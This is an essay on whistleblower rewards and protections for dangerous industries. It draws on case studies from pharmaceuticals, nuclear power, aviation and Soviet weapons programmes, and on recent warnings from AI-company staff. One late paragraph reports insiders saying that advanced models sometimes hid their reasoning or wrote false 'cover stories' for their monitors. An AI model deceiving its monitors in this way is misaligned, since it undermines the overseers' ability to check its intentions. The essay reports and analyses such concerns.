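When companies must disclose their safeguards, insiders can sometimes be rewarded for reporting dangers that are otherwise lawful, because a false disclosure is a violation that can carry a penalty. The SEC could already pay for a tip that an AI company had misled its investors about a safety failure. The Justice Department uses the False Claims Act against government contractors and grant recipients that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements. By the same reasoning, a technician might have a claim against a university that took federal money while falsely certifying that its pathogen laboratory followed the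 safety rules. These rewards would not be available to an insider whose employer had told the truth about a dangerous project.

A government could instead pay a fixed sum for a warning that experts confirm, whether or not anyone broke the law. Software companies already pay outsiders who find security flaws in their products. The money could come from fees on AI developers, who will already be helping to fund New York's oversight. Deciding what a warning is worth would be difficult. Without a penalty to base the sum on, officials would have to estimate how likely an accident had been and how bad it would have been, and specialists often disagree about both.

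Fixed payments could also distort the work of safety teams, whose job is to find dangers. A researcher might keep a discovery from her manager for a few weeks so she can report it to the government for payment. The SEC cuts awards for delay and raises them for internal reporting, and doing the same here would reduce that temptation. Beri and Baker also suggest that auditors and others who already have strong reasons to find wrongdoing should perhaps not qualify on the same terms as everyone else.

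### Two designs for AI

Beri and Baker propose a central office for the whole AI industry that would investigate tips and pay rewards. People could report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and the office would advise those who were unsure whether they had seen a violation. It could also deal with chip smuggling and, in an international version, with countries that secretly broke an agreement on AI. Foreign witnesses could receive special visas. The rewards would come from penalties, so the design depends on having rules to enforce.

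Ganz and Koch leave rewards out of their model law and aim to ensure that whistleblowers do not lose by reporting. The law would protect reports of serious danger even if no one had broken a rule. A company that retaliated would have to compensate for lost shares and pay a fine based on its revenue, ideally to the person it had harmed. If the fine were 0.1% of revenue, a company with $5 billion in revenue would owe $5 million, more than Kokotajlo stood to lose. But the whistleblower would receive the money only after proving retaliation, perhaps years later, and someone whose career suffered in ways that no court could trace to the report would get nothing.

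A legislature could both reward people who expose violations and fully compensate people punished for reporting dangers that are legal. Beri and Baker would introduce rewards gradually, extending them to more laws over time. They warn that if penalties and rewards are very large from the start, companies might resist other regulation and could cite the programme as a reason not to accept audits.

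## What insiders' reports have achieved

Protecting and paying whistleblowers makes sense only if their reports change something. Beri and Baker studied what happened to whistleblowers in 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic studies.

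| Feature of the case | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
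| Lost the job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |

The ranges reflect gaps in the evidence. The lower figure counts all unclear cases as "no", and the higher figure counts them all as "yes".

Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who stood to earn large rewards but still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. At least two-thirds of the people in the 30 cases made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years.

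Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how often reporting works. Suppose that 50 whistleblowers succeed and become well known. The success rate would be 50% if 100 people had tried and 5% if 1,000 had, but a random sample of 30 of the 50 would look the same either way.

Fame can distort the other rates as well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that employers punish 30% of all whistleblowers, and that a case is three times as likely to become famous if the employer punished someone. The share of famous whistleblowers who suffered retaliation would then be

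(0.30 × 3) ÷ (0.30 × 3 + 0.70) ≈ 56%,

which is close to the lower figure in the table. The 13% who sought anonymity is probably too low for a similar reason, since people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. Single cases cannot supply the missing rates either, but they do show how a report led to a change or where it got stuck.

### Becky McClain and Pfizer

Becky McClain worked as a molecular biologist at Pfizer's laboratory in Groton, Connecticut. She complained to the company about an odour in the laboratory and about desks placed beside the lab benches. She also came to believe a colleague's genetically engineered virus had infected her in 2003 and was causing attacks of temporary paralysis. According to *McClain v. Pfizer Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2011), she took medical leave in February 2004, and talks about her return failed because she and Pfizer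 disagreed over whether it had fixed the safety problems. Pfizer dismissed her in May 2005.

In April 2010 a jury found that Pfizer had retaliated against her for raising safety concerns, and awarded her $1.37 million. The judge added about $457,000 for legal fees and $469,000 in punitive damages, bringing the total to roughly $2.3 million. An appeals court upheld the award in December 2012, according to The Day's *Appeals court backs scientist in Pfizer retaliation case*.

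The jury did not decide whether the virus had made McClain ill. The judge had dismissed that claim before the trial, for lack of evidence and because it was a matter for workers' compensation (Pollack and Wilson, 2010). Pfizer said that its own investigation had found a safe workplace and no infection, and that it had fired her for failing to return to work for 11 months.

McClain needed the virus's genetic sequence to test her suspicion, but Pfizer treated it as a trade secret. She says in an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Becky McClain Pfizer and The Battle for Biotech Lab Safety*, that the workers' compensation authorities ruled that trade secrets outweighed her right to the records. By her account, Pfizer eventually gave her a partial sequence containing an element that could explain the paralysis, then replaced it with another and called the first a mistake. She also says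 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, never inspected the laboratory. Pfizer said OSHA had looked into her claims and found the workplace safe. Both statements could be true if OSHA relied on documents rather than a visit.

The case brought McClain compensation ten years after the suspected exposure, but little visible change in laboratory safety. When reporters asked OSHA's new head about it in 2010, he conceded that the agency's standards had "many gaps" and said it planned to cover more infectious agents. OSHA later worked on an infectious disease rule, though there is no evidence that her case prompted it. The agency withdrew the proposal in April 2025, according to J. J. Keller, a company that advises employers on safety rules.

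### The Millstone nuclear plant

George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities in Connecticut, had much more effect. When workers refuelled Unit 1 at the company's Millstone plant, they routinely moved all the hot fuel into a storage pool. The reactor's safety studies assumed they would move only part of it, and the pool's cooling system could not handle the heat from a full load. Galatis first pursued the problem inside the company. On 21 August 1995, he and a citizens' group petitioned the nuclear regulator, the NRC, alleging that the company had knowingly broken the terms of its licence for about 20 years (NRC, 1996).

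All three Millstone reactors had shut down by early 1996. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) says that Unit 1 never restarted, and that one of the other two stayed closed for more than two years and the other for more than three. The company also paid a $2.1 million fine, then a record. The NRC's commissioners had to approve any restart, and the NRC (1996) ordered the company to hire an independent third party to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. The effects reached other plants too. When the NRC surveyed refuelling practices nationwide, it found that nine sites, with 15 reactors, had to change their procedures or licence terms.

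Others at Millstone had raised many safety concerns and harassment claims since the late 1980s, before Galatis complained. The NRC had confirmed many of them and cited the company for violations, but the company had not fixed the underlying problems. The petition led to a public meeting near the plant, while the NRC's inspector general was examining the agency's conduct. In March 1996 *Time* put the story on its cover. The NRC had tolerated unfinished repairs for years and could no longer do so without public scrutiny, though it is impossible to say which of these pressures mattered most.

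Galatis told *Time* that the company had harassed him and lowered his performance rating. In 1999 an NRC review team found enough evidence to conclude that the company had punished three other employees for raising safety concerns in 1993 and 1995. It did not find enough evidence in a third case, which involved three dismissals in 1996.

### Doubts that stayed inside Boeing

Some Boeing employees saw signs of danger in the 737 MAX years before two of the planes crashed. The aircraft's MCAS software could automatically push the nose down in response to a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

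In September 2020, the US House transportation committee published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. It found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and had judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing employees called authorised representatives check the company's work on behalf of the aviation regulator, the FAA. At least four of them knew about the simulator result, but none of those who knew told the FAA.

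The representatives knew whom to tell, and telling the FAA was part of their role, but Boeing paid their salaries. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued. He wrote to the chief executive after the first crash and testified to Congress in December 2019, after the second. Investigators mainly blamed the software and the way pilots were expected to respond to it, so halting production might not have prevented either crash.

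After two fatal crashes, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and Boeing redesigned its MCAS flight-control software to compare readings from two sensors. In December 2020 Congress tightened the certification rules and extended whistleblower protection to aircraft manufacturers' staff.

### Vladimir Pasechnik and Vil Mirzayanov

Foreign inspectors had no power to demand records from Soviet biological laboratories, as a regulator could have demanded Boeing's test records. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for no routine inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons work through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Satellite photographs could not show what was happening inside the buildings. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet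 officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise.

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western intelligence had believed. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts denied everything. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia then agreed to further visits, but these stopped within a few years, and Western experts never saw its main military laboratories.

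Pasechnik gave the inspectors a reason to visit particular buildings and an idea of what to look for there, both of which they had lacked. But he spoke only after the programme had been breaking the treaty for about 15 years, and he lived in England for the rest of his life.

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist whose job at a Moscow weapons institute was to make sure that foreign spies could not detect traces of its work in the surrounding air and water. In 1991, and in more detail in September 1992, he told his country's newspapers that Russia had developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while it was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The authorities jailed him in October 1992 and tried him in secret for revealing state secrets, then dropped the case in March 1994 after protests from abroad. He later moved to the United States.

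His disclosure had little effect on the treaty for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned the use of any poison as a weapon, but its lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection did not include Novichok agents. Governments added them in November 2019, 27 years after his main article. By then, someone had used one in an attempt to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman had died. Mirzayanov's case also involves an information hazard, because he published the agents' chemical structures in a 2008 book, and details that could help a government prepare for an attack could also interest a poisoner.

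### Citizens as treaty inspectors

The physicist Joseph Rotblat wanted disarmament treaties to rely on insiders by design. He had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In a 1993 essay on *societal verification*, he proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every member state to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to tell an international authority about any attempt to break the treaty. Scientists and engineers would be especially important, since a secret weapons programme can't do without them.

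Whistleblowing adds to ordinary inspection because a government preparing to cheat can hide a building from inspectors but not from the staff who work there. It must then worry that anyone it recruits might report it. But the governments most likely to cheat are also the least likely to honour a law protecting whistleblowers. Russia prosecuted Mirzayanov for telling the truth, and Pasechnik felt able to talk only after defecting.

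Researchers now propose something similar for AI. Beri and Baker cite two 2025 papers on how countries could verify an international agreement limiting AI development. A country that secretly broke such an agreement could gain from its competitors' restraint, and an international whistleblower programme would make it more likely to be caught. Outsiders may be able to count a data centre's chips or measure its electricity use, but an engineer there knows whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

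Delayed reports are a bigger problem for AI than they were for weapons. Pasechnik's information was still useful after 15 years because the laboratories and stocks still existed. Training an AI model takes months, and the finished model can be copied. If news of a violation took three years to emerge, as it typically did in Beri and Baker's continuing cases, the violating country might have built several more generations of models by then. Insider reports would therefore work better as a supplement to continuous monitoring of chips than as a substitute for it.

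### Warnings from inside AI companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and accused him of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. That July the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had not told the public.

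The break-in made Aschenbrenner's concern look reasonable. OpenAI has since strengthened its security, but there is no public evidence that his memo led to the improvements. He lost his job, then published a widely read series of essays and founded an investment fund.

Press coverage of OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 had a clearer effect. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the company backed down. Reporters had the documents, the terms were hard to defend, and OpenAI could drop them at once without slowing its research.

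*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said no company or country wanted to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

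Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the petition and that both companies publicly backed it. Most signatories therefore risked little by joining, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence of courage than it looks. In 2024, by contrast, most of the current employees who signed the open letter on the right to warn hid their names. The petition shows that staff can now discuss the general danger openly, but it revealed no company's secrets.

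Jacob Coxon took a larger personal risk. He resigned from Anthropic two months before his stock options were due to vest, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. When he left on 8 September, he wrote that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

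The replies were more informative than the original posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo points out in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Amodei also published a plan to keep building. An insider who reports a danger gives managers no new reason to stop if they already accept that the danger is real.

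Politicians reacted quickly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Three senators from opposite ends of the debate joined on one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would propose a pause in AI development. New York's city council, which was already considering a package of AI bills, invited Coxon to testify in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon had drawn political attention to the subject, but Congress had not passed a law in response.

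Staff seem to have had more influence when they pressed their own employers on specific decisions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. The company backed the Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, California's bill on independent audits.

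The cancelled donation and the support for the two bills are documented changes in conduct, but their causes are disputed. OpenAI told Curi that its positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said executives were responding to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. Elite researchers have unusual leverage, because very few people can replace them and competitors have offered some of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October suggests that this leverage has limits.

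In November, the employees who spoke to Mills about unreleased models described their fears in more technical detail. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, one of the main ways of checking a model's intentions is becoming less reliable. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, but Anthropic did not say that employees' complaints had led to the delay.

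### When many people know and nobody speaks

Sayidali and colleagues write that employees see AI's risks first. That is a good reason to protect them, but they cannot be relied on to report what they see. Engineers at other American reactors knew they were refuelling in the same way as Millstone, and the practice continued until Galatis complained about his own plant. Biopreparat and related institutes employed tens of thousands of people. Many knew only a small part of the work, but hundreds of senior staff must have understood its purpose, and none had exposed it to the West before Pasechnik did. At Texas A&M University, people who knew that a colleague had caught a dangerous infection did not report it to the authorities for a year.

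People stay silent for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Engineers at other reactors may have thought their practice was legal, in which case neither protection nor a reward would have made them report it. Boeing's representatives understood their duty, but their employer pressured them. Soviet scientists could expect prison for speaking out.

In some cases where nobody seems to have spoken up, someone did and was ignored. Sayidali and colleagues say that nobody had spoken up before the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, or the financial crisis of 2008. But Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman about the company's accounts in August 2001, nearly four months before the bankruptcy. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst and one of the few outsiders in Beri and Baker's sample, told the Securities and Exchange Commission for years that Bernard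 Madoff was running a fraud. Madoff's scheme collapsed in December 2008 because he ran out of money.

Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing. No public account describes an employee taking those warnings to a regulator. More than a thousand AI employees signed a petition about the dangers of their industry, but they did so in the two weeks after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

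*Illustration, with invented figures.* Suppose that 20% of laboratories are hiding a serious danger. Over a year, an insider alerts the authorities at 40% of these laboratories, and at 5% of the others someone sends a mistaken or malicious report. When a report arrives, the chance that the danger is real is

(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

If a year passes without a report, the chance that a laboratory is hiding a danger is

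(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 14%.

One report raises the regulator's estimate of the danger from 20% to 67%. A year without reports is a poor reason to cancel an inspection, because it lowers the estimate only from 20% to 14%.
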